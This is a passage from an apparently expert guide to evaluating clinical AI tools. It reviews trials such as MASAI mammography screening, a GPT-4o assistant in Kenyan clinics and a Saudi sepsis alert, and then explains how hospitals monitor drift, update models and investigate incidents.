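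More recent reviews have found similar results. Ceccarelli and colleagues searched up to January 2026 and classed 40 of 54 trials (74%) as positive, but the positive results were of very different kinds. One trial measured how much people enjoyed an exercise app. In another, therapists submitted their notes sooner, but their patients did no better. In 12 of the 54 trials, the comparison group got no treatment or was on a waiting list.

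Trials in heart care are more often run at several sites. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 trials, of which 18 (58%) had more than one site. The share was 28.6% in *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (Zah, Grbic and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 84 studies of digital health tools, some without a comparison group. Of the 31 heart care trials, 22 (71%) reported a significant benefit, but most of the benefits were in how care was delivered, such as the time taken to get an image, and only seven trials were at low risk of bias.

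The reviews cover different kinds of tool and share some trials, so the drop from 81% to 74% to 71% doesn't mean that tools are getting worse.

A few trials have measured deaths. One that Ceccarelli and colleagues include, with 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan, tested software that read heart tracings and alerted doctors to patients at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the other patients (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

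The largest trial in the review by Ong and colleagues tested whether giving British general practices AI stethoscopes and training increased new diagnoses of heart failure. Among 1.55 million patients, the rate was no higher with the stethoscopes (ratio 0.94, 0.86 to 1.02). Most of these patients were probably never examined with one, so the trial shows that supplying the device was not enough to raise the number of diagnoses, but provides little evidence of how well it detects heart failure.

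### Breast screening in Sweden

In the MASAI trial, which supported giving doubtful mammograms more attention, radiologists found more cancers with the software, but the extra cancers could have been harmless. The trial's main result, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), is therefore a count of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

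The researchers randomised 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. The software helped determine whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas. The comparison group had the usual two readers. The table combines figures from the paper and from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

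| | With software | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers had decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of interval cancer rates between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the software narrowly met this standard. The standard is sensible for a tool that also reduced radiologists' workload. But ecancer's statement that the software reduced interval cancers by 12% is too strong, since the data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer to 18% more.

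The main possible harm is overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have troubled the patient. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may have been harmless. Sensitivity can't be used to tell the two apart, because finding a harmless cancer at screening also raises it. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. The trial did not compare deaths. Results from later screening rounds should help to show how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

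The result applies most directly to programmes like Sweden's, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and less directly to countries where only one does. The trial also used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and the researchers did not record ethnicity.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The Kenyan trial had a less clear result. Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. For 52 of them, GPT-4o read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. The other 51 used the same electronic record without GPT-4o.

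The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians judged each reported problem. Neither the researchers nor the physicians knew which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed slightly more often in the GPT-4o group (102 of 4,693 patients) than in the other (94 of 4,654), but the adjusted odds ratio leaned in the assistant's favour (0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups were unevenly spread across the 16 clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the GPT-4o patients and 9% of the others, while another supplied 2% and 13%. If failures were more common at the first clinic, the raw figures would make the assistant look worse than it was. The adjustment is reasonable,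 but the result is not strong evidence either way because its direction depends on that adjustment.

The trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for software that only gives advice. Detecting a fall to 1.5%, which is closer to the adjusted result, would have required more than 30,000 patients under the same assumptions.

The assistant did improve the notes. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate in the GPT-4o group. But clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so better notes don't prove that care improved. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same chain of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment with a nearly identical assistant.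 A hospital that relied on that study alone might have expected a clearer benefit for patients.

Some of the benefit may have been lost because clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. Physicians judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them and partly followed 57.3%.

The researchers recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and attributed none to the assistant. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the GPT-4o group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized. The confidence interval for the odds of either outcome ranges from 70% lower with the assistant to nearly double, so the data don't establish that the assistant "was safe", as the paper's summary states. The discussion section does acknowledge that the trial can't show the two groups were equally safe.

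The clinics belong to a private urban network that already audits its clinicians, which may have left less room for improvement than in a rural or public clinic. Two of the researchers hold stock options in the company that runs the clinics. OpenAI gave the company computing credits and technical help but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

### A sepsis alert in Saudi hospitals

The best evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives comes from a tool that doesn't use machine learning. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2025), Arabi and colleagues tested an alert that fires when a patient has at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. They ran a stepped-wedge trial on 45 wards in five hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. The alert first ran silently on every ward. Every two months, it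 became visible to staff on another five wards, in random order. The silent period let the researchers compare flagged patients whose clinicians saw the alert with flagged patients whose clinicians didn't.

The trial included 60,055 patients. According to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts. In the 12 hours after an alert, patients were also 1.3 times as likely to have a lactate test and about twice as likely to have intravenous fluids ordered. This makes the result more believable, because staff evidently acted on the alerts.

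The visible alerts may also have caused harm. Resuscitation calls, newly started kidney dialysis and *C. difficile* infections were more common with them, although fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure. A hospital that copied the system would want to track all of these outcomes.

Timing is the main weakness of the design. Patients with visible alerts were in hospital later in the study, on average, than those without, and the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through it. The researchers adjusted for time, but no adjustment can fully separate the alert's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in those two years.

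NEJM Journal Watch reports that staff also received training, and that nurses and doctors were expected to acknowledge and document each alert, so a hospital that installs only the software may not get the same result.

The evidence that machine-learning sepsis tools reduce deaths is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two non-randomised studies that reported 17% and 19% fewer deaths. The study that reported 19% compared patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours with patients whose clinicians did not. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, when patients would do better anyway. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand that gives evidence of better care, but not yet of fewer deaths. In that trial,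 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without one.

Find Trial's *UMMS SEPSys sepsis prediction and RESCUE deterioration risk scoring for adult inpatients* lists a larger, planned stepped-wedge trial of two machine-learning scores at eight sites in Maryland, with about 150,000 patients. Since a three-sign rule may already reduce deaths, a hospital should ask whether a more complicated tool does better than that rule, not just better than no tool.

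### How fully trials report harms

Two checklists from 2020 set out what trials of AI should report. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, which researchers write before the trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the finished report. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should, among other things, name the software version, say how they handled poor-quality input, and describe the tool's errors or explain why they didn't analyse them.

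*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* found that the median trial of 65 met 90% of the checklist. But many items are easy to meet, such as saying that the trial involved AI, and the ones that matter most for safety are often missing. In Ko and colleagues' review of 74 reports of generative AI trials, most reports did not fully describe the tool's errors, and none fully described how the researchers handled poor-quality input, although this item required answers to as many as eight questions. Only nine of the reports cited CONSORT-AI.

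Many trials don't measure harms. Zah and colleagues found that 21.4% of their 84 studies assessed safety. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, the two studies that planned to monitor adverse events relied mainly on side effects that patients reported. This method works for side effects such as a drug rash, but patients can't report that a doctor overlooked something because the software gave no warning.

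*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the general checklist for trial protocols, distinguishes looking for harms systematically from waiting for someone to mention them. In a trial of a sepsis tool, researchers could decide in advance to count unnecessary antibiotics, sepsis cases that staff recognised late and delays for other patients, both in the group with the tool and in the group without it. If they look harder in the group with the tool, the tool will seem more dangerous than it is.

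### When the model changes before the trial ends

Critics of trials argue that models now change too fast to be tested this way. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its main result was published in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) gives the software version as Transpara 1.7.0. The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and much stronger models were available by the time its results appeared in 2026. A hospital choosing a tool today will rarely be offered the exact version that researchers tested.

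Trials can be faster than this suggests. The Kenyan researchers enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. They submitted the paper five months after enrolment ended, and the journal took nearly six more months to accept it, so analysis and publication took much longer than the trial itself. Some outcomes take years to measure, though. A trial that counts the cancers that appear within two years of a screening has to follow patients for those two years.

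Platform trials are one proposed way to test tools that are updated often. Researchers keep a single trial running with one comparison group, and add or drop versions of a tool under rules they set at the start. This avoids the delay of setting up a new trial for each version, but each version still needs enough patients of its own. Researchers also have to compare those patients mainly with people who joined the comparison group in the same period. If a vendor updates its model every three months and each comparison requires 9,000 patients, only a large network of clinics could keep up.

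A hospital can instead keep using the version that passed the trial. This is realistic for software that the hospital runs itself and that does one narrow task, such as scoring mammograms. It is harder with a language model on a vendor's servers, because the vendor may withdraw that version. Staying on the old version also means keeping faults that a later one has fixed.

The most persuasive reply is that a trial can test how a tool is used as well as the tool itself. MASAI tested a rule for deciding how many radiologists read each mammogram, and the Saudi trial tested an alert that staff had to acknowledge. Those findings should still apply to a new version of the software, provided that it is at least as accurate on local patients. In Kenya, clinicians fully followed a fifth of the red alerts. A better model might have given better advice, but it would not by itself have made clinicians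 fully follow more of the alerts.

This reasoning has limits because a new version can also change how people behave. If a model becomes right so often that clinicians stop checking it, an old trial in which clinicians did check it no longer reflects how it is used. A hospital could reasonably accept a more accurate version of the mammography software after a silent trial. But if the new version also wrote the radiologist's report, or removed the remaining radiologist, the MASAI result would no longer apply and the hospital would need a new trial.

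## Monitoring a tool in use and updating it

A trial shows how a tool performed during a particular period, but a hospital may use it for years while its patients, equipment and care change.

### Why performance changes after launch

In *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021) group the causes into changes in patients, practice and administration. A hospital may start taking referrals from a new area, adopt a treatment that makes an outcome rarer, or switch to a new coding system. New scanners can alter every image the tool receives.

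Some changes are sudden. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn et al., 2025) cites a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which led staff to disable it temporarily. Other changes are brief. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina et al., 2025) describes pilots of a system that records every use of an AI tool. In New York, the system logged 2.9 million predictions from an Epic model that predicts missed appointments. The model's AUROC was 0.646 overall and fell by up to 0.084 during heatwaves, storms and floods. Retraining would do little about these drops, but a clinic could ignore the predictions on those days.

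A tool may also change how clinicians behave. In an intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues logged a model called BEACON that warns of organ failure. Clinicians ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of its alarms for circulatory failure, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or the clinicians may have noticed the same deterioration themselves.

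BEACON's predictions depended on when these tests were done. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. A low score could therefore mean that nobody had tested the patient recently. The developers had looked for this effect in stored data and found little, but they had excluded the times when measurements were missing. So monitoring can also reveal faults that a tool had from the start.

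### Writing the monitoring plan

The team should decide before launch what it will measure, what result will require action and who will act. The table shows a possible plan for the X-ray tool, with some limits taken from its silent trial.

| What to measure | How often | Limit | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films with no score after two minutes | Daily, automatically | More than 1% | The duty engineer returns the list to order of arrival |
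| Number of flags | Weekly | More than 15 a day on average | The radiology analyst looks for the cause |
| Waiting times of unflagged films | Weekly | Any film over an hour | The medical director adds staff or pauses the tool |
| Mix of scanners, ages and departments | Monthly | A large shift since local validation | The head of radiology orders a new local test |
| Collapsed lungs the tool missed on films taken before treatment | Weekly, on a control chart | The chart's warning limit | The head of radiology investigates and can switch the tool off |
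| Sensitivity by age, sex and scanner | Every six months, on the past year's cases | Clearly below 95% in any group | The medical director restricts the tool's use |

Results for individual patient groups require a longer period of data collection because each group has fewer cases. If a tenth of the collapsed lungs are in patients under 25, three months provide about 36 cases in that group, and a sensitivity near 95% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A full year of data reduces the margin to between three and four points.

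The plan must also specify where the correct diagnoses come from. Radiologists' reports are available within hours, but they leave out any collapsed lung that both the tool and the radiologist missed. The analyst can find some of these missed cases by searching for patients who had a chest drain inserted or were diagnosed by CT in the following days.

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the films that software has reported as normal without them. This is a sensible way to find common errors, but it is slow to find rare ones. The X-ray tool misses about one collapsed lung in every 900 unflagged films, so reading 50 a month would probably reveal none in a year.

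*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides monitoring between developers, who track drift and system stability, and hospitals, which check that the tool is safe in their clinical workflow. Developers can compare many sites, while hospitals know what happened to their own patients. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, most of the US hospitals that monitored their tools in 2024 had no continuous way to detect drift.

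### Comparing the inputs with earlier ones

The quickest check compares the tool's current inputs with those from the local validation. One measure, included in the review by Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides the inputs into categories and adds up this quantity for all of them:

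(share now − share before) × ln(share now ÷ share before)

Suppose portable machines took 30% of films during the local validation and take 50% now. The portable films contribute 0.20 × ln(0.50 ÷ 0.30), or 0.10, and the others contribute −0.20 × ln(0.50 ÷ 0.70), or 0.07. The population stability index (PSI) is their sum, 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates a small shift and one above 0.25 a large shift, so this result is worth investigating but wouldn't require a new test.

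An analyst who checks one input at a time can miss a change in how inputs combine. For example, the shares of elderly patients and portable X-rays might both stay the same while the portable machine moves from the young patients' ward to the elderly patients' ward.

Checking a tool's inputs doesn't require outcomes, which is a great advantage when outcomes arrive late. But it can't show whether performance has changed. Concept shift can change patients' risks without altering any input, and a large shift in the inputs might not make the predictions worse. If the tool predicts death within six months, the team could see that its patients had changed but have to wait half a year to find out whether the predictions had become worse.

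### Comparing expected and observed outcomes

Once outcomes are available, the team can check calibration with the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E):

O/E = number of events ÷ sum of the predicted risks

Suppose a tool predicts an average risk of 10% for 1,000 patients, but only 60 of the expected 100 events occur. The observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio is 0.6, and the calibration has failed. The AUROC may still be unchanged since launch, because it measures only how well the tool ranks patients by risk. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk of 10% is now treating people whose real risk is about 6%.

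Chance can't plausibly explain a shortfall of 40 events in 1,000 patients. With 100 patients, six events instead of ten would mean very little.

*A next-generation prediction risk model for acute myocardial infarction* proposes checking the ratio every quarter, recalibrating if it moves by more than 20%, and naming an accountable clinical lead. A fixed limit suits large hospitals better than small ones. A hospital with 10,000 encounters a year, 1.8% of them involving sepsis, would expect 45 sepsis cases a quarter, and chance alone would push its ratio past the limit about once every six quarters. Checking only after about 100 expected cases would reduce these false alarms to about one check in 20.

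The ratio can also be perfect when the predictions are wrong. If half the patients have a predicted risk of 5% and a true risk of 8%, and the others have a predicted risk of 15% and a true risk of 12%, the errors cancel out. The overall ratio can also hide errors in small groups. In New York, patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, compared with a predicted 31.7%, but evening appointments made up only 0.07% of all predictions.

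The O/E ratio lags when outcomes take time to observe. If the outcome is death within 30 days, the team must leave out patients it has followed for less than 30 days, or it will count some future deaths as survivals. The review by Andersen and colleagues includes a proposal to use deaths within five days as an early substitute. This could mislead if a new treatment postponed deaths from the first week to the third.

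### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time and signals when it changes more than chance would normally explain. Some variation is normal. For example, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that one COVID-19 tool had an AUROC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, and between 0.66 and 0.74 in different parts of that period.

The simplest type, the Shewhart chart, usually sets its limits three standard deviations from the average. With 28 collapsed lungs a week and a sensitivity of 95%, the X-ray tool misses 1.4 a week on average. The upper limit is about 4.9, so the chart signals in any week with five or more misses. If sensitivity falls to 90%, the average doubles to 2.8, but the chart will signal in only about one week in seven.

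A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at detecting a small, lasting decline because it adds up the excess from week to week:

new total = old total + misses this week − 2.1, or 0 if the result is negative

The 2.1 subtracted from each week's misses is halfway between the acceptable average of 1.4 and the unacceptable 2.8. If the tool misses 3, 2, 4, 3 and 3 cases in five successive weeks, the running total is 0.9, 0.8, 2.7, 3.6 and then 4.5. With a warning limit of 4, the chart signals in the fifth week, although no single week had five misses. A lower limit would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

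In Bern, Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM chart to track the difference in BEACON's AUROC between men and women. For circulatory failure, the overall AUROC was 0.87 in men and 0.81 in women. The gap reached 0.311 in one 18-day period in early 2026, and the CUSUM briefly passed its warning limit before falling again. The researchers attributed the spike to small numbers, which is plausible because the whole pilot included only 64 women. A hospital that retrained the model at the first warning would probably have been responding to chance variation.

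A control chart of outcomes can't show a problem until the outcomes are known. In breast screening, a missed cancer may not come to light for two years, so a team might instead track how many women the software recommends recalling for more tests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a prospective study at two screening services. After about two weeks, the software's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers adjusted the thresholds, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They could spot the excess quickly from recall rates, but couldn't tell from those rates whether the new thresholds missed more cancers. The mix of women attending also varied so much from week to week that drift would have been hard to detect.

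### When a tool's success looks like failure

Even complete and timely outcome data can mislead the team if using the tool changes the outcomes. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, so its PPV is 40%. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the 40 from deteriorating. The records then show that 20 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated, so the PPV appears to be 20%.

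The other measures are distorted too. If ten unflagged patients deteriorate, the true sensitivity is 40 of 50, or 80%, but the sensitivity calculated from the records is 20 of 30, or 67%. The O/E ratio among flagged patients falls to 0.5 even if every prediction was right.

A tool retrained on these records would underestimate the danger of the warning signs by half. If the treatment had prevented nearly all the events, the tool would rate the signs as harmless. The new version would then stop flagging these patients, doctors would stop treating them early, and the events would return. El Arab and colleagues cite a review that warns about retraining on data already altered by a model's use.

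The team can look for this effect by recording which treatments followed each flag and calculating the O/E ratio separately for flagged and unflagged patients. A ratio near 1 in unflagged patients and 0.5 in treated, flagged patients suggests that the treatment is working, but the tool could instead have started to overestimate only the higher risks. Patients whose clinicians can't see the scores provide a more reliable comparison, but withholding the scores raises the ethical problem discussed under silent trials.

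Training on older records as well as new ones may help. Guo and colleagues describe a simulation of a related problem, in which a model's false alarms influence the diagnoses that staff record, and the next version is trained on those diagnoses. Refitting the model on all available data protected it better than refitting it on recent data alone.

### What the reviews found

Andersen and colleagues found 39 sources on monitoring methods in searches that ended in November 2023. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine described methods that had been tested or implemented in clinical care. Three covered fairness, and only one of those had put its method into practice. The most common measures included sensitivity, PPV and AUROC, but the sources gave few reasons for choosing them.

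The review probably missed some monitoring, because it excluded sources that didn't specify a measure or statistical method. The only official guideline it found seemed to assume that a hospital always has the true outcomes.

*Maturity Framework for Operationalizing Machine Learning Applications in Health Care*, a later review (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025), found continuous monitoring in 14 of 19 projects and retraining on new data in 13. These figures appear more encouraging, but they are weak evidence about ordinary hospitals because the review looked specifically for projects with organised systems for running models and included proofs of concept.

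The pilots by Noori and colleagues, run on live systems in three countries, show that detailed records can expose faults and sometimes lead to a change. In Bern, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention, and the unit stopped sending them those alarms. The pilots lasted three to ten months and don't establish that monitoring improved patients' outcomes.

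Guo and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of drift. Calibration worsened in all 11 that measured it, and the ability to rank patients worsened in three of 12. A hospital can't use these counts to estimate how often models drift, because the review included only studies that had tried to correct drift, and researchers probably chose data where they expected it. The three studies with worse ranking all used data from the same hospital, where a change of record system seems to have been an important cause. Thirteen of the 15 studies used logistic regression, so the findings may not apply to image-reading tools or language models.

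### Recalibrating, retraining or replacing the tool

The right remedy depends on the cause, so the team should first look for a simple technical fault. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that correcting errors introduced by a change in information systems can sometimes restore performance. If a laboratory starts reporting a result in different units, converting the values back to the original units is safer than retraining the model on the new ones.

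| Remedy | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data | A unit, code or file format has changed | Another system change brings the fault back |
| Recalibrate | The tool ranks patients well but its risks are wrong | Real treatment benefits get mistaken for lower risk |
| Retrain | The inputs now relate differently to the outcome | The model learns the tool's own effects or forgets rare cases |
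| Replace | Repairs don't work or a better tool exists | The new tool needs its own validation and silent trial |

**Recalibration** is usually the easiest update. For the tool with an O/E ratio of 0.6, the team could multiply every patient's odds by about 0.57, which turns a predicted 10% into 6% and a predicted 20% into about 13%. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends estimating the correction from 6 to 12 months of local admissions. The hospital's own data team can do this using only the predictions and outcomes, without access to the model's internal workings. In the studies Guo and colleagues reviewed, recalibration consistently improved calibration, and full refitting often did no better.

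**Retraining** can do more, but it can also make a model worse at things it used to do well. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) warn that an updated model may lose what it learned about rare conditions or particular groups of patients, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To guard against this, the team can test every new version on a fixed set of older and unusual cases.

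**Replacement** makes sense when smaller updates can't restore performance. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* predicts that some models will have a limited life because they deteriorate beyond repair, better models appear, or clinical practice makes them obsolete.

Davis and colleagues tested a cautious way to choose between updates, using records of 1.7 million operations on US veterans. They used 2013 data to build models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then followed the models through 2023. The software continually re-estimated how closely predicted risks matched outcomes, signalled when the mismatch grew, and identified which recent patients reflected the new conditions. A statistical test on those patients' data then selected the most conservative option that was adequate, from no change to a flexible recalibration.

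The method recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. It stabilised calibration for the death and pneumonia models and restored calibration and accuracy for the readmission model. But the readmission model's sensitivity ended up below its starting level, so a hospital that used it to find high-risk patients might have considered the update a failure.

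The effects on different groups of patients were hard to predict. For pneumonia, accuracy fell more in Black patients than in White patients over the ten years, and the updates improved it in both groups without closing the gap. For readmission, the updates brought the accuracy gap between men and women nearly back to its original size, but they improved calibration more in men, who had 91% of the operations. The study was retrospective, so the predictions never influenced anyone's care. It still gives good reason to check every update by group, even if the previous version performed equally well across groups.

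An update can help one hospital and harm another. Suppose two hospitals share a sepsis tool that has 80% sensitivity at both, and the larger one has 900 of their 1,000 yearly cases. The vendor retrains the tool mainly on the larger hospital's data, and sensitivity rises to 88% there but falls to 65% at the smaller hospital. Combined sensitivity rises from 80% to about 86%, but the smaller hospital misses 35 cases a year instead of 20. Each site should therefore run the new version in the background, without showing clinicians its output, while the old one stays in use. It should also keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back. If the sites need different corrections, they can share a model and recalibrate it separately.

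### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Updates to a medical device can also require regulatory review. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its application to market an AI device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. For the X-ray tool, a plan might allow retraining on films from new scanners, as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set stays at or above 95% in every age group and false flags don't increase. Extending the tool to children would change its intended use and would probably require a new application.

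The FDA issued its first final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*). It issued the current version in August 2025, which covers the main routes to market and explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other countries may follow, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for such plans in 2026 (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

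These plans make it easier to correct drift promptly, and they encourage manufacturers to set the standard for an update before seeing its results. But a change can meet the manufacturer's standard and still work badly on a particular hospital's patients. The hospital should ask for a description of the plan and for notice of each change, and repeat its local tests after each one.

Regulation of generative AI devices is less settled. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess these devices and monitor them after launch. The paper had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. A change plan is poorly suited to a device built on another company's language model, because the device maker may not know in advance what that company will change.

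### Language models that the vendor changes remotely

If a hospital's drafting tool runs on a vendor's servers, its behaviour may change overnight. Guan and colleagues cite an early study in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. They treat this as drift, but some of the difference may have been ordinary variation between runs.

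A hospital can distinguish random variation in a model's answers from a real change by running a fixed set of cases several times on the same day. In a three-month pilot at UC San Diego Health, repeated runs of a language model that extracted information for sepsis reporting agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% on whether the patient had an infection. If same-day runs usually disagree on 5% of answers, and this week's answers differ from last month's on 12%, something has probably changed. Clinicians then need to check whether the new answers are better or worse.

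The hospital should run these cases every week and whenever the vendor announces a change. It should also store the model version, the instructions and the record template with every output, because updating any of them can change the output. A contract that lets the hospital keep the old version for a few weeks would give it time to test the new one. If the vendor won't name its versions or announce changes, the hospital should limit the tool to tasks where staff can easily catch a mistake.

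If another language model grades the answers, that model can change too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends regularly having the grading model re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already graded. If its scores for the same texts change, the model has changed. These old cases can't show whether the model grades reliably for current patients, so clinicians should also grade a sample of new cases.

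Detecting a change in the rate of rare errors requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 2% to 4% of notes, clinicians would have to grade about 1,140 notes from each version. At five minutes a note, that is 95 hours of work per version. They can check more quickly whether an update has brought back a known fault by using a smaller set of difficult cases, including ones the tool has got wrong before, but this can't measure the error rate in ordinary notes.

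## Reporting incidents and withdrawing a tool

Monitoring measures a tool's results across many patients. Some faults show up earlier, when one patient is hurt or nearly hurt, but the hospital can learn from that case only if someone notices that the tool contributed to it.

### Why harm involving AI is hard to see

When a tool fails to flag a problem, people can overlook its part in the resulting injury, as with the missed lung nodule that Karraz and Shahin imagine. Similarly, a sepsis tool might give a patient a low score, leading a busy nurse to check his blood pressure less often. The nurse may not remember the score, and the incident will probably be reported as a failure by staff to monitor him.

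Staff may also be unable to tell whether an output was wrong. ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people, mostly safety, quality and risk managers. When asked whether they had seen an incorrect or misleading AI output in the past year, 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% were unsure.

Other faults can't be detected from any single patient. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical tool that gives 100 patients an 80% risk of a disease that only 30 of them have. The tool is badly calibrated, but no doctor treating one of the 70 healthy patients would report a malfunction, because an 80% risk allows for some healthy patients. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it without filing a report.

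When someone does file a report, it may not identify the software precisely enough. If the vendor has updated its model, a report that gives only the product's name doesn't show whether the update introduced the fault or fixed it.

### What an incident record should hold

ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* advises organisations to document when AI informs a diagnostic decision. The hospital has to do this routinely, because it can't reconstruct the details after an injury. For the X-ray tool, an incident record might look like this:

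| What to record | Invented example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Film scored at 22:11, read at 23:40 | Whether the output came before the decision |
| Software version and threshold | Version 3.2, flag at 0.60 | Whether an update caused the fault |
| Input | A link to the original film | Whether the tool received the right data |
| Output, including "no flag" | Score 0.41, no flag | Whether the tool or the display was wrong |
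| What staff saw and did | The radiologist opened the film in its turn | Whether the output affected care |
| Working conditions | One radiologist on duty, 60 films waiting | Whether staff could have caught the error |
| Outcome | Chest drain at 00:30, two days in intensive care | How serious the harm was |
| Who reported it | The night radiologist, with a phone number | Whom the investigator can ask for details |

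Near misses belong in the same system, since a wrong output that a radiologist caught on Monday may get past a colleague on Friday.

### Investigating a false negative

Babic and colleagues describe a report about the HeartFlow Analysis, which uses a CT scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow to the heart. In January 2019 a patient received a negative result from the test, but later developed serious chest pain. Doctors found that the result was a false negative and sent the patient for urgent cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the heart or its arteries. The company investigated and blamed a mistake by an analyst, not the software.

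The published account says little about how the company reached that conclusion. A hospital investigating the same case could proceed as follows:

1. **Protect other patients.** The hospital treats the patient and decides whether doctors should stop relying on negative results until it knows more.
2. **Save the evidence.** Staff keep the original scan, the result, the version number and the logs before an update overwrites anything.
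3. **Build a timeline.** The investigator establishes who saw the negative result, and whether it led a doctor to cancel a test or send the patient home.
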